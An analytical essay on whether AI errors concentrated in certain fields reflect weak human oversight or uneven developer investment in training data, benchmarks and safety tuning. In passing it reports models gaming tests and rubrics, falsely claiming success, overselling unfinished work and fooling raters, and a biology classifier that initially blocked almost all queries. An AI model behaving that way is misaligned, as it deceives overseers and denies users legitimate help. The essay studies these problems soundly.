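# Uneven developer investment across fields as a confound in judging human oversight of AI

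## The inference from errors in a field to weak human oversight

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Its developers train it in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers then use post-training to make the model useful, accurate and safe. Much of post-training relies on raters, people who judge model answers so that developers can use their judgments to train or evaluate a model.

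Models make more errors in some fields than in others. One explanation is that training works only where raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, and errors get through elsewhere. On this view, errors will get through in every field once models know more than the people who judge them. But developers also spend very unequally on different fields, and a neglected field could show more errors even with excellent raters. Weighing the two explanations requires knowing how a rater's opinion affects a model's behaviour.

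### From a rater's judgment to a model's behaviour

The best-known route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that are scored highly by people or by a model imitating people's judgments. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps, which developers repeat in rounds.

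The language model answers a prompt, often twice, and a rater marks the better answer. Casper and colleagues write this as *y* = *f*(*H*, *x*, *ε*), where *x* is the answer or pair of answers, *H* the human, *ε* random noise and *y* the resulting feedback. Developers then train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, so that its scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible. They need it because the last step requires far more scores than people could supply. In that step, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, commonly with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.

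The feedback in this procedure depends on the rater and what the rater sees, not directly on what is true. Random errors largely cancel out over many comparisons, but an error that most raters share does not, and the reward model learns it as if it were a preference.

When a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, one answer might be correct, short and full of qualifications, while another confidently cites a statute that does not exist. A property lawyer would prefer the correct answer, but a rater with no legal training and only a few minutes may well prefer the other. If enough raters do, the reward model will score confidence and citations highly, and the language model will learn to produce more of both. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model aiming to deceive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that current methods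 often learn what correlates with human approval instead of what causes it.

Casper and colleagues collected cases of raters missing important problems. In one, researchers used human feedback on flat images to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because raters could not tell this from reaching for it from that angle. In another, people with unlimited time to look for critical errors in a model's summaries missed more than half of them. People also overlooked security holes that coding assistants had introduced. This last case makes it harder to classify whole fields as easy or hard to judge. Programming usually counts as easy because one can run the code, but doing so may not reveal security holes.

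Developers no longer rely only on human raters. Some get preferences from another AI system, while others give a grading model a rubric, which is a written list of scored criteria for a good answer. The old weakness can return with rubrics. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that an agent's output may superficially satisfy a rubric even though the intended work hasn't been done. In such a pipeline, human oversight comes from the people who wrote the rubric or judged the examples the grader learned from.

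### Checkability and oversight quality

The claim that raters judge a field badly could refer to the field's checkability or to its oversight quality. Checkability is how reliably a person with ordinary time and tools can tell right answers from wrong ones in the field. Oversight quality is how accurate the judgments used to train a model were, which depends on checkability but also on whom the developer hired to judge.

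*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference, although its experiment had another purpose. Five people answered the same 100 multiple-choice questions, drawn largely from practice papers for school, university and professional exams. Without AI help, four of them scored 57% and the fifth scored 84%. Five other people answered questions about long stories, and one scored 89% while the rest scored 49%. The researchers left both high scorers out of their results because the design required participants who lacked the relevant knowledge or skill, whereas a developer looking for raters would have wanted those two.

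Any fluent, college-educated reader should be able to answer the story questions after reading the story, which is about 5,000 words long and takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The experiment allowed five minutes, and more paid time would have produced better judgments about the same material. Participants also scored up to 36 percentage points higher when they could question an unreliable chat assistant than when they worked unaided. These results come from ten people who were answering questions, not rating answers for a model's training, so the results don't show how much a model's errors would have fallen with better judges.

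A developer cannot always get better human judgments by spending more. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus, and others are easy only for specialists. For the hardest, human judgment is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that choosing and training judges more carefully would be enough. A developer can hire tax lawyers to judge answers about tax law, but there may be nobody it can hire to judge which line of research will prove useful in ten years.

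### The inference and its assumptions

With these terms the argument from errors to oversight runs as follows.

1. Raters judge answers accurately in some fields and inaccurately in others.
2. Post-training rewards what raters approve, so in the badly judged fields it rewards some wrong answers that look right.
3. Models make more errors in the badly judged fields.
4. Weak oversight therefore causes at least part of the extra error.
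5. Once models exceed their raters everywhere, every field will resemble the badly judged ones, and errors that nobody notices will spread.

The inference treats the fields as a natural experiment, a situation in which circumstances rather than a researcher determine which cases are exposed to a supposed cause. In a lottery for school places, for example, families who win and families who lose differ only by luck, so later differences between their children are evidence of the school's effect. The inference appeals to people who study AI because nobody can yet put people in charge of a model that surpasses them at everything, and the uneven abilities of today's raters seem to offer a small preview.

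Chance makes the lottery families comparable, but nothing similar does so for fields. The inference holds only if well-judged and badly judged fields are alike in everything else that affects error, including how much reliable text on the subject went into pretraining, how hard the test questions are, how quickly wrong answers come to light, and how much work the developer put in. The error counts are also suspect, because where only specialists can tell which answers are wrong, an evaluation that relies on ordinary graders will miss errors in the very fields where, according to the argument, most errors should occur.

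The forecast about future models depends on a separate assumption that a layperson grading a legal answer today is in much the same position as an expert grading a superhuman answer later. One difference is that a lawyer can find the layperson's mistake, which lets the developer correct the training data, but no more knowledgeable person could check the expert's grading.

### Who argues this way

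One part of this argument, the idea of using present-day fields as practice, comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her example was GPT-3, a language model that had absorbed more about illness than most people know but did not reliably give good health advice. She proposed "sandwiching", which means choosing a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than a group of experts, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the experts' judgments without involving the experts in the training. Bowman and colleagues built their experiment on this design.

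Cotra was proposing research and did not compare error rates between fields. She thought GPT-3 gave poor advice because it was imitating a random internet user, and she did not blame raters. One commenter on her post worried that the problem would be too easy, because anyone who wanted expert medical advice from the model could fine-tune it on a corpus of such advice. That remark implies a rival explanation for errors in a field, which is that developers may not have invested in training the model there.

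Casper and colleagues class people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, meaning that no improvement within RLHF would fully remove it. They expect the problem to be worst with superhuman models. Their evidence consists of separate cases in which people judged badly, and it does not compare model errors between fields that people judge well and fields that they judge badly.

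Ryan Greenblatt comes closer to making the full inference in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research. He reports that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on tasks that are large or difficult, that fall outside routine software engineering, or that a program cannot easily check. He suspects the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. He gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on the kind of work he does now, but thinks it very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree.

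Greenblatt's essay rests mostly on his own use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, also reported that some agents appear to be lying about their work. The cause is harder to establish, because the tasks on which Greenblatt sees the problem are hard to check but also harder in general, and he says his usage lies outside the main uses Anthropic is targeting. Any of these could produce what he saw.

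Bowkis and colleagues work out this reasoning for one activity, research on making AI systems safe. They argue that if developers train an agent on flawed human judgments, its mistakes will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They cite figures from developers' own reports as signs of trouble in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures show how models behave under impossible demands, but they cover only coding and so reveal very little about differences between fields. The paper's remark about writing is more relevant to those differences. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that models write well because people can judge writing reliably and because developers have trained models on similar tasks, and their argument doesn't require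 them to choose between these explanations.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a late-2025 essay from inside Anthropic, challenges part of this inference. It shares the worry about overseeing systems smarter than their overseers but argues that this problem has not really arrived, since people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly. If so, present errors are a poor sample of future ones. This claim conflicts less than it may seem to with the evidence on careless or unqualified raters, because it concerns what a competent reviewer could find, and a hurried rater often finds much less.

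The other essay, Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), reports that his colleagues made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite concentrating their oversight research on them for much of 2025. Leike guesses that this is because the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels do not benefit from reasoning, though he admits that they do not really know. If he is right, the lack of progress supports the oversight explanation less than it first appears to. For one weakness on fuzzy tasks, models' poor sense of which research is worth doing, he suggests targeted training data.

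### The rival explanation

Developer investment in a field includes targeted data, specialist labour, training environments, evaluations and safety tuning. Suppose a developer pays engineers to write thousands of programming exercises with automatic tests, but spends nothing on the parking and building rules of small towns. Anyone with the rulebook can check an answer about those rules in a few minutes, yet the model may still make far more errors about them than about programming because nobody worked on the subject. An observer who assumed that the rules must be harder to judge would be wrong about the cause. This mistake is easier to make if developers tend to spend more on fields where answers are easy to check. Checkability and accuracy would then rise together across fields even if raters' mistakes had no effect, and investment would be a confound, a factor that accompanies the supposed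 cause and also affects the outcome. However, some of the money goes to hiring better judges, and that part of the investment reduces errors by improving oversight.

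## Where developers concentrate specialist data and training

After pretraining, much of what a developer spends on a field goes to tasks, which are problems that a model can attempt many times and that can be scored on each attempt. Pretraining could use text already on the internet, but *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that developers and their suppliers have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. Kourabi and Patel write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, and parts of their account are their own estimates. A task's cost depends heavily on who or what can score the attempts.

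### From a specialist's hour to a training signal

In medicine, law or finance, the work usually starts with a specialist. Kourabi and Patel describe contractors who design a task, write the solution they would expect and specify what should earn a reward. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, follows one such contractor, the emergency physician Alice Chiao. She works for Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers. Chiao puts cases from her own practice to the model, both as a worried parent might and in the jargon of a hospital intake form. When an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a better one. Mercor's experts also draw up a rubric after consulting others in their field and grade answers against it. The developer then trains the model to earn good grades.

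With a rubric, an hour of a specialist's time covers more answers, because a grading model can apply her criteria to every answer the model gives to the same prompt.

Suppose a property lawyer writes a question about a landlord who has kept a deposit. Her rubric has three criteria worth three points each: the answer gives the right deadline for returning the money, it names the compensation the tenant can claim, and every law it cites exists. The model writes four answers, and the grading model awards them 9, 6, 3 and 0 points. The learning algorithm now has to turn these scores into changes to the model. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, describe a common way of doing so, which compares each score with the average of the others:

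*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (sum of the other scores) / (*G* − 1)

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, *G* is the number of answers and *A*ᵢ is the advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the change. The best answer has an advantage of 9 − 3 = 6, and the others have 2, −2 and −6. The algorithm makes the model more likely to write text like the answers with positive advantages and less likely to write text like the others, which raises scores over many prompts.

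If all four answers had earned 9 points, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Kojic and colleagues discard prompts whose answers all get the same score. Specialists therefore have to write tasks that the current model gets right only some of the time, and a task stops being useful once the model has mastered it. This may be one reason the work keeps moving towards people with rarer skills. A product manager at Mercor said that software engineers now need experience in a niche programming language or outstanding results in coding competitions, according to Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*.

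The grading model applies only the criteria the lawyer wrote. If she did not think to penalise dangerous advice, an answer that also tells the tenant to stop paying rent can still earn nine points. Her hour of work therefore counts as both investment and oversight.

Some subjects are hard to train for in this way even when experts are available. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Gold that his company hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. People disagree about what is funny, so paying for specialists did not give the developer a standard that they could write down. Foody proposes finding experts who know the humour of particular places. His account is only an anecdote, as he gave no measurement of how much the first attempt had helped.

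### Tests and known answers

A developer can do without most of this labour in programming. Kourabi and Patel illustrate the process with SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, and expect the large developers to work similarly. The process starts with 450,000 pull requests (programmers' proposals to change shared code) from 30,000 public code repositories. Many pull requests come with tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

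Automatic filters keep the pull requests that solve a well-described problem and that add or alter tests. A language model then works out how to install the software, and the system runs the tests before and after the programmer's change. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the change, every failing test passes afterwards, and no passing test breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks. A model in training receives the problem description and writes its own change, and the same tests score it.

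Developers can also create coding tasks by having a language model plant bugs in working code and keeping every bug that makes at least one test fail. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from the code-hosting site GitHub.

This process still relies on human judgment. Programmers wrote those tests, mostly for their own purposes, and then published them, so a developer can reuse them with little extra work. A developer looking for legal tasks won't find hundreds of thousands of court filings, each with a program for grading alternative drafts.

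The work is much slower in finance, which lacks such a supply. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI had engaged more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models and expected each to submit one a week. At that rate, a hundred bankers would need about four years to produce as many financial models as SWE-rebench has tasks. A spreadsheet for a corporate restructuring takes much more work than the typical bug fix, and an AI model may learn more from it, so the comparison is a better guide to the effort of producing training data than to its benefit.

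Mathematical work is easy to check when the answer is already known. For most of the maths in Mellum 2, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. Kojic and colleagues write that they chose automatic checking over RLHF because every training prompt could be checked unambiguously, so they didn't need a reward model, whose errors could have steered the training.

Developers pay for code partly because it is cheap to grade and partly because it can improve a model's reasoning. Semafor's *Inside Turing, the company gathering human data for every major AI company* describes a meeting before the release of GPT-4 at which OpenAI's researchers asked Turing, a supplier of contract software engineers, for people to complete programming tasks. OpenAI had found that adding code to GPT-3's training data improved the model's reasoning. Some of the spending on programming is therefore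 also meant to improve performance in other fields, and a breakdown of spending by field, if one existed, would not show this.

### The market for experts

Developers buy most specialist labour through intermediaries such as Mercor, which started as a recruitment platform, and its competitors Surge AI, Handshake and Micro1. Scale AI was one of the largest suppliers until Meta invested about $14 billion in it in 2025, after which several other developers mostly stopped using it.

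Gold cites an analyst at PitchBook, a private investment data company, who estimates that the industry is worth at least $17 billion. It is unclear whether this means annual sales or something broader. Reported revenues for individual suppliers are much smaller. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024 and believe Surge's is close to $1 billion a year, while Gold puts Mercor's above $500 million a year. The $17 billion figure is evidence of a large market, but it can't be taken as the amount developers pay experts each year.

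Advertised pay gives some idea of what an hour of specialist work costs in different fields. Fast Company Middle East collected several of Mercor's listings in late 2025, and a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint in January 2026 added others. The figures below are offers and reported rates, not averages of what people earned.

| Work | Pay per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert, bilingual in Spanish | $20–60 | Fast Company Middle East |
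| Video editor | up to $45 | Mint |
| Recreation worker | $60–80 | Fast Company Middle East |
| Legal expert | $90–120 | Fast Company Middle East |
| Poet | up to $150 | Mint |
| Former investment banker, for OpenAI | $150 | El Chmouri |
| General practitioner in Ireland | $160–185 | Fast Company Middle East |
| Dermatologist | up to $250 | Mint |

These rates reflect how scarce the experts are and how well they are paid elsewhere, but they don't measure how many hours developers buy. A poet can earn more than a lawyer on this list, but that doesn't mean developers spend more on poetry than on law. The best available evidence on volume is Foody's statement to Gold that Mercor's clients most often want software engineers, followed by experts in finance, medicine and law. Foody has a commercial interest in how the market looks, but Kourabi and Patel also put coding first. They add that spending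 on photography, music and design has picked up.

Suppliers' claims about their own size need more caution. Mercor told Fast Company Middle East that it paid its experts more than $1.5 million a day, at an average above $85 an hour, while Gold later reported more than $1 million a day. At that rate, the higher figure would buy about 17,600 hours a day, or the full-time work of about 2,200 people. According to the *Journal* article, Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, a post announcing that investors had valued Mercor at $20 billion, Foody (2026) claims a network of more than five million experts and says they are paid to train models. The network has presumably grown, but a number that large probably includes many people who have registered but done little work.

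OpenAI's project with the bankers, code-named Mercury, is unusually well documented because El Chmouri had access to internal documents and a person familiar with the work. Applicants talked to a chatbot for about 20 minutes, then took tests on financial statements and modelling. Those hired wrote prompts and built Excel models for transactions such as public offerings and restructurings. They had to follow industry conventions, including margin widths and italics for percentages. A reviewer commented on each model, and the contractor fixed the problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that the company works with experts in different fields and that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay them.

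A later project, Project Stagecraft, covers much more of the economy. Handshake AI runs it for OpenAI with some 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, Business Insider reported in April 2026. According to a summary in DigitalToday, a South Korean technology outlet, the work spans jobs from livestock farming to composing music and flying airliners. Contractors invent a persona based on their own industry experience and write a request as if asking a colleague for help. They also provide the background, the reference material and the finished product they expect. In one example, a specialist nurse wants a ten-page review of the medical literature on a disease. Handshake reviews each submission twice, once with an expert from the industry, and OpenAI reportedly does a third review. One contractor put the minimum pay at $50 an hour.

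Stagecraft's instructions limit it to work that a person can do entirely on a computer, so the farming tasks presumably concern records and plans more than animals. According to the guide, the data is for mapping economically relevant tasks and evaluating the model, although Business Insider's report also connects the project with training. Whether the data is also used for training matters for judging investment, because a developer can test a model on a subject without teaching it that subject.

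Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* relays a January 2026 *Wired* report that OpenAI and Handshake also asked contractors to upload real documents, spreadsheets and presentations from past jobs, each with the request that had prompted it. The companies preferred complicated work that had taken a long time. A developer can get realistic examples this way without paying for the original hours, but only in occupations whose members keep such files and are free to share them.

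Developers also differ in which fields they emphasise. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys training environments from more than a dozen suppliers, still mainly for programming but increasingly for computer use and biology. They think that OpenAI spends more on data overall because it is pursuing more areas at once, and that separate teams at Google DeepMind make their own purchases, mostly for coding and computer use. They give few prices, but report that copies of commercial websites on which agents can practise cost about $20,000 each. OpenAI has bought hundreds, which implies a total cost of at least several million dollars. Training on these copies is not specific to one profession, since a model that learns to fill in forms on a copied website may become more useful to both accountants and travel agents.

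### Benchmarks as a measure of attention

A more systematic approach is to count public benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers and developers test models. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, gathered 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total. Agents are systems that carry out a series of steps in an interactive setting such as a web browser. The researchers argue that benchmarks shape both what developers train agents to do and how they evaluate them.

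The study compared the benchmark tasks with O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each of 1,016 occupations, grouped into 23 job families. GPT-5 tagged each benchmark task with every branch of the database it matched. Another language model sorted each occupation's tasks into digital and physical work, and official 2024 figures provided the number of workers and their pay.

ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop contain about two-thirds of the 72,342 benchmark tasks, and many of these are near-repeats. To avoid thousands of redundant tags, the researchers drew tasks from each large benchmark in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little to the range of work covered. This left 10,288 tasks. All but three benchmarks contributed at most 300 tasks each. Human annotators who checked samples of GPT-5's tags agreed with about nine in ten. They mostly disagreed on vague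 tasks, such as a request to build a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or computing.

Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks are overwhelmingly concentrated in the job family that O\*NET calls "Computer and Mathematical", where most of them involve programming. That family accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Several other job families barely appear, even though their work is largely digital. Management is 88% digital but has 1.4% of the examples, law is 70% digital but has 0.3%, and architecture and engineering are 71% digital but have 0.7%. Sorting the tasks by skill shows the same imbalance. Much of the benchmarks involves getting information and working with computers, which the researchers estimate represent only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Few tasks involve dealing with other people.

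The percentages for law and management are shares of 19,179 examples, a total that matches neither the full set of tasks nor the sample. Since 77% of the examples belong to more than one job family, 19,179 may be the number of tags rather than tasks, but the paper does not explain it. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but this is unlikely to change the overall pattern, because law's share would still be tiny if it were several times larger.

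Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to researchers favouring convenient work, with clear instructions and easily verified results. If developers do the same, they will tend to invest more heavily in fields where results are easy to check.

Models may still be tested in a field that has a low count in this study. The researchers excluded benchmarks that ask for a single answer, such as a multiple-choice law exam, and they acknowledge that many fields neglected by agent benchmarks are well covered by these simpler ones. The count also gives equal weight to tasks that took very different amounts of labour to create. GDPval, an OpenAI evaluation covering 44 occupations, contributed 220 tasks to the sample. Kourabi and Patel report that the experts who helped to create it had an average of 14 years' experience. ColBench contributed 860 tasks, which Wang and colleagues describe as automatically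 generated and simple. The GDPval tasks almost certainly took more labour in total.

Counts of public benchmarks leave out private work. Most companies that build training environments keep them closed and sell them to developers under exclusive contracts, according to Kourabi and Patel. The spreadsheets from Project Mercury would not appear in such a count, so finance could look neglected while OpenAI was paying a hundred bankers to work on it.

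Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* covers a different selection of 29 benchmarks and counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its O\*NET tasks matches five or more benchmark prompts. By this standard, 208 of 923 occupations are covered, and six of the 22 job families have no coverage. Of the 18,797 tasks in the database, 924 meet the five-prompt threshold. Mercor combines these counts with other researchers' estimates of how workers divide their time and concludes that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

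Mercor sells evaluations and training data, so it benefits from a finding that most work still needs them. The company acknowledges that its method also pushes the estimate in that direction, because it counts only the 29 benchmarks on its list. It excluded benchmarks that the best models have already mastered, and it limited the number from each job family because software engineering would otherwise have dominated. Even with that limit, the benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, compared with 21 of 56 in management and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners.

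Law made up only 0.3% of the examples in the university study, yet Mercor counts five of seven legal occupations as covered. The two results are compatible because the first measures law's share of examples and the second measures how many legal occupations are covered. In the university study, 0.3% of 19,179 examples is about 58, which could put five or more on several legal tasks, enough to mark a few occupations as covered. Law can therefore count as covered while receiving a tiny fraction of the effort that goes into programming. The benchmarks also differ, since Mercor deliberately gave software less weight and included its own tests.

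Mercor reports that, within law, its benchmarks heavily cover the tasks of lawyers that AI could plausibly do, but barely cover the equally suitable tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks. More generally, it finds that a task is more likely to be covered if it belongs to an occupation with a large total wage bill. Wang and colleagues emphasise a different pattern, but the two could both be true if programming is favoured because it is convenient and other professions are chosen by market size.

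Court clerks' work is a real counterpart to the example of small-town parking rules. The form and fee of a filing are easy to check, yet few benchmarks cover such work. A lawyer's prediction of how a case will end is much harder to check. If models made more errors on clerks' work than on lawyers' work, neglect by developers would be a more likely cause than weak human judgment.

### The training mixes of open models

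Benchmarks show what people test, but for some open models, which anyone can download, readers can also see what went into training. One example is Mellum 2, from JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers. Kojic and colleagues trained one version that answers directly and another that reasons at length first, and they list the reinforcement-learning prompts for each.

| Domain | Direct version | Reasoning version | Main form of checking |
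|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 57,500 (22%) | 57,500 (22%) | tests |
| Mathematics | 60,000 (23%) | 72,000 (28%) | comparison with a known answer |
| Use of software tools | 36,000 (14%) | 31,000 (12%) | comparison with the correct action or end state |
| Following instructions | 49,500 (19%) | 53,500 (21%) | automatic check of each rule |
| Reasoning puzzles | 35,000 (13%) | 35,000 (13%) | a program for each type of puzzle |
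| Knowledge | 22,500 (9%) | 10,000 (4%) | multiple-choice key |

Programming is the only profession with its own row. A question about contract law would most likely fall under knowledge, a pool of multiple-choice questions on physics, biology, the humanities, engineering and several other subjects. Kojic and colleagues reduced this pool because they had noticed that too many multiple-choice questions made the model worse at following instructions. A model can therefore get too little training in a subject because its developers were protecting another ability, without anyone having decided that the subject was unimportant.

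The emphasis on code began in pretraining, where code rose from 23% of the text to 42% and then 59% over three phases. JetBrains chose this mix, which would differ for a general-purpose chatbot, because it wanted a model specialised in software engineering.

More general open models sort their data in much the same way. *CausalMix* (2026) follows Tülu 3, a published set of post-training data and methods, in dividing data into coding, instruction following, mathematical reasoning, knowledge recall and safety. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, describes reinforcement learning on subsets that include mathematics, instruction following and general prompts. Because these categories name abilities, it is hard to find out how much of the data concerns tenancy, nursing or tax, even when the data is public.

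Researchers can identify the subjects by labelling the prompts afterwards. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports such a breakdown for 5,000 chat prompts drawn from existing datasets. Technology and computing made up 24.0%, business and finance 10.2%, and mathematics and statistics 4.4%. The prompts were used in an experiment and do not represent any developer's training mix, but the results are a reason for caution about using shares of data to measure investment. A model trained on these mostly non-mathematical prompts scored 79.2% on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for a model trained on mathematics problems with known answers. Training in one field had improved performance in another, or had strengthened abilities that both fields need.

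Prompt counts also don't measure cost. JetBrains took most of the mathematics prompts for Mellum 2 from collections that others had already released. A developer could have spent far more on a few thousand legal tasks than JetBrains did on 60,000 mathematics prompts, and the legal tasks would still be a negligible share of the prompts.

### What developers disclose

No major developer appears to publish its spending by field, which would be a direct measure of where it concentrates its efforts. Financial reports are much coarser. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, the prospectus that Anthropic released in October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. This covers the chips, data centres and power needed both to train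 models and to run them for customers, and readers cannot tell from it how much training went into medicine or law.

The suppliers could fill part of the gap, but Fast Company Middle East reports that many decline to name their clients, citing confidentiality, and often do not tell the experts which company's model they are working on. Developers also sometimes order the same kind of data from several suppliers to compare the results, so no single supplier's records would be complete.

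Records of the hours contractors work must still exist. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, according to the *Journal* article, and it knows each person's profession because it recruits by profession. Total hours by field, even without clients' names, would be much better evidence of investment than counts of benchmarks or advertised pay rates.

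## Safety tuning on selected topics and its effect on measured error

Developers disclose little about what they spend on medicine or law, but they publish a lot about safety tuning. This is the part of post-training that teaches a model when to refuse, warn, hedge or refer a user to help on chosen topics. Their documents from 2025 and 2026 describe dedicated work on self-harm and mental health, biology, cybersecurity and elections. Developers choose such topics mainly because of the harm a bad response could do. Tuning only some topics complicates comparisons between fields, because it can change how often a model answers without changing the information stored in it.

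### What the work consists of

Safety tuning usually starts with a policy on which requests a model should help with and which it should decline. For elections, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists rules against using its Claude models for deceptive campaigns or misleading information about voting. Anthropic also rewards Claude during training for treating political viewpoints even-handedly. It then tests the models on 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, such as requests to write campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, which implies one failure. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, they responded appropriately 94% and 90% of the time, respectively.

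Safety work can also include referring users to outside information. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now shows American users registration deadlines and voting locations compiled by Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation. ChatGPT could therefore make fewer errors about polling places even if the underlying model had learned nothing new about them.

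Anthropic trains Claude to handle conversations about suicide and self-harm using human preference data and data generated from the company's view of how Claude should behave, with advice from in-house experts on both. A classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations, also triggers a banner directing the user to human support. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, slightly above the 97.2% for its predecessor, Opus 4.1. In longer conversations, the rate rose from 56% for Opus 4.1 to 86% for Opus 4.5, so a test of single messages alone would have missed most of the improvement.

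In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers separate from the main model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of users. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, in what Anthropic calls a fallback.

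Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts and retrained it on new data. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. This is not safety tuning in the strict sense, because Anthropic retrained the classifier rather than Fable 5, but it has the same effect on measurement. Evaluators who tested Fable 5 on biology a few months apart could get different results from the same model.

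### OpenAI's work with clinicians

The best-documented programme concerns mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to an update that OpenAI deployed on 3 October 2025 to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. Some clinicians wrote ideal responses to prompts, some rated or analysed the responses of different models, and others advised on the overall approach.

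OpenAI first mapped the kinds of harm that could occur and began measuring how often they did. It checked its definitions and policies with outside experts, trained the model, and then measured again. Throughout, it used detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations to train and score the model.

| Topic | Acceptable responses, automated scoring | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Estimated fall in undesired responses in actual use |
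|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 97% | 42% | about 80% |

The automated scores come from more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model looks worse on them than it would on ordinary conversations. The same guides shaped both the training and the scoring, so a score of 92% is good evidence that the model learned what OpenAI wanted, but weaker evidence that people in distress received better help.

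The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check, although the clinicians belonged to the network that had helped with the training. Under automated scoring, failures fell by 94% for emotional reliance, 89% for psychosis and mania, and 61% for self-harm, whereas the clinicians saw the largest improvement in self-harm. The results may differ because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the previous GPT-5.

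Clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a response was desirable, so mental health responses are hard to judge even for specialists. Yet concentrated effort appears to have changed the model's behaviour a great deal. That counts against the idea that how badly a model performs in a field depends only on how hard its responses are to check. It does not show that investment works without better oversight, because much of this investment went to hiring better judges.

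General accuracy did not improve. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate, or how often the model made up an answer, rose from 49% to 52%. If both are shares of all the questions, the model declined to answer about 5% before the update and 4% after. But scores rose for eight of nine other kinds of prohibited content, by between 1 and 12.5 percentage points. Either the training carried over to those topics or OpenAI had worked on them too.

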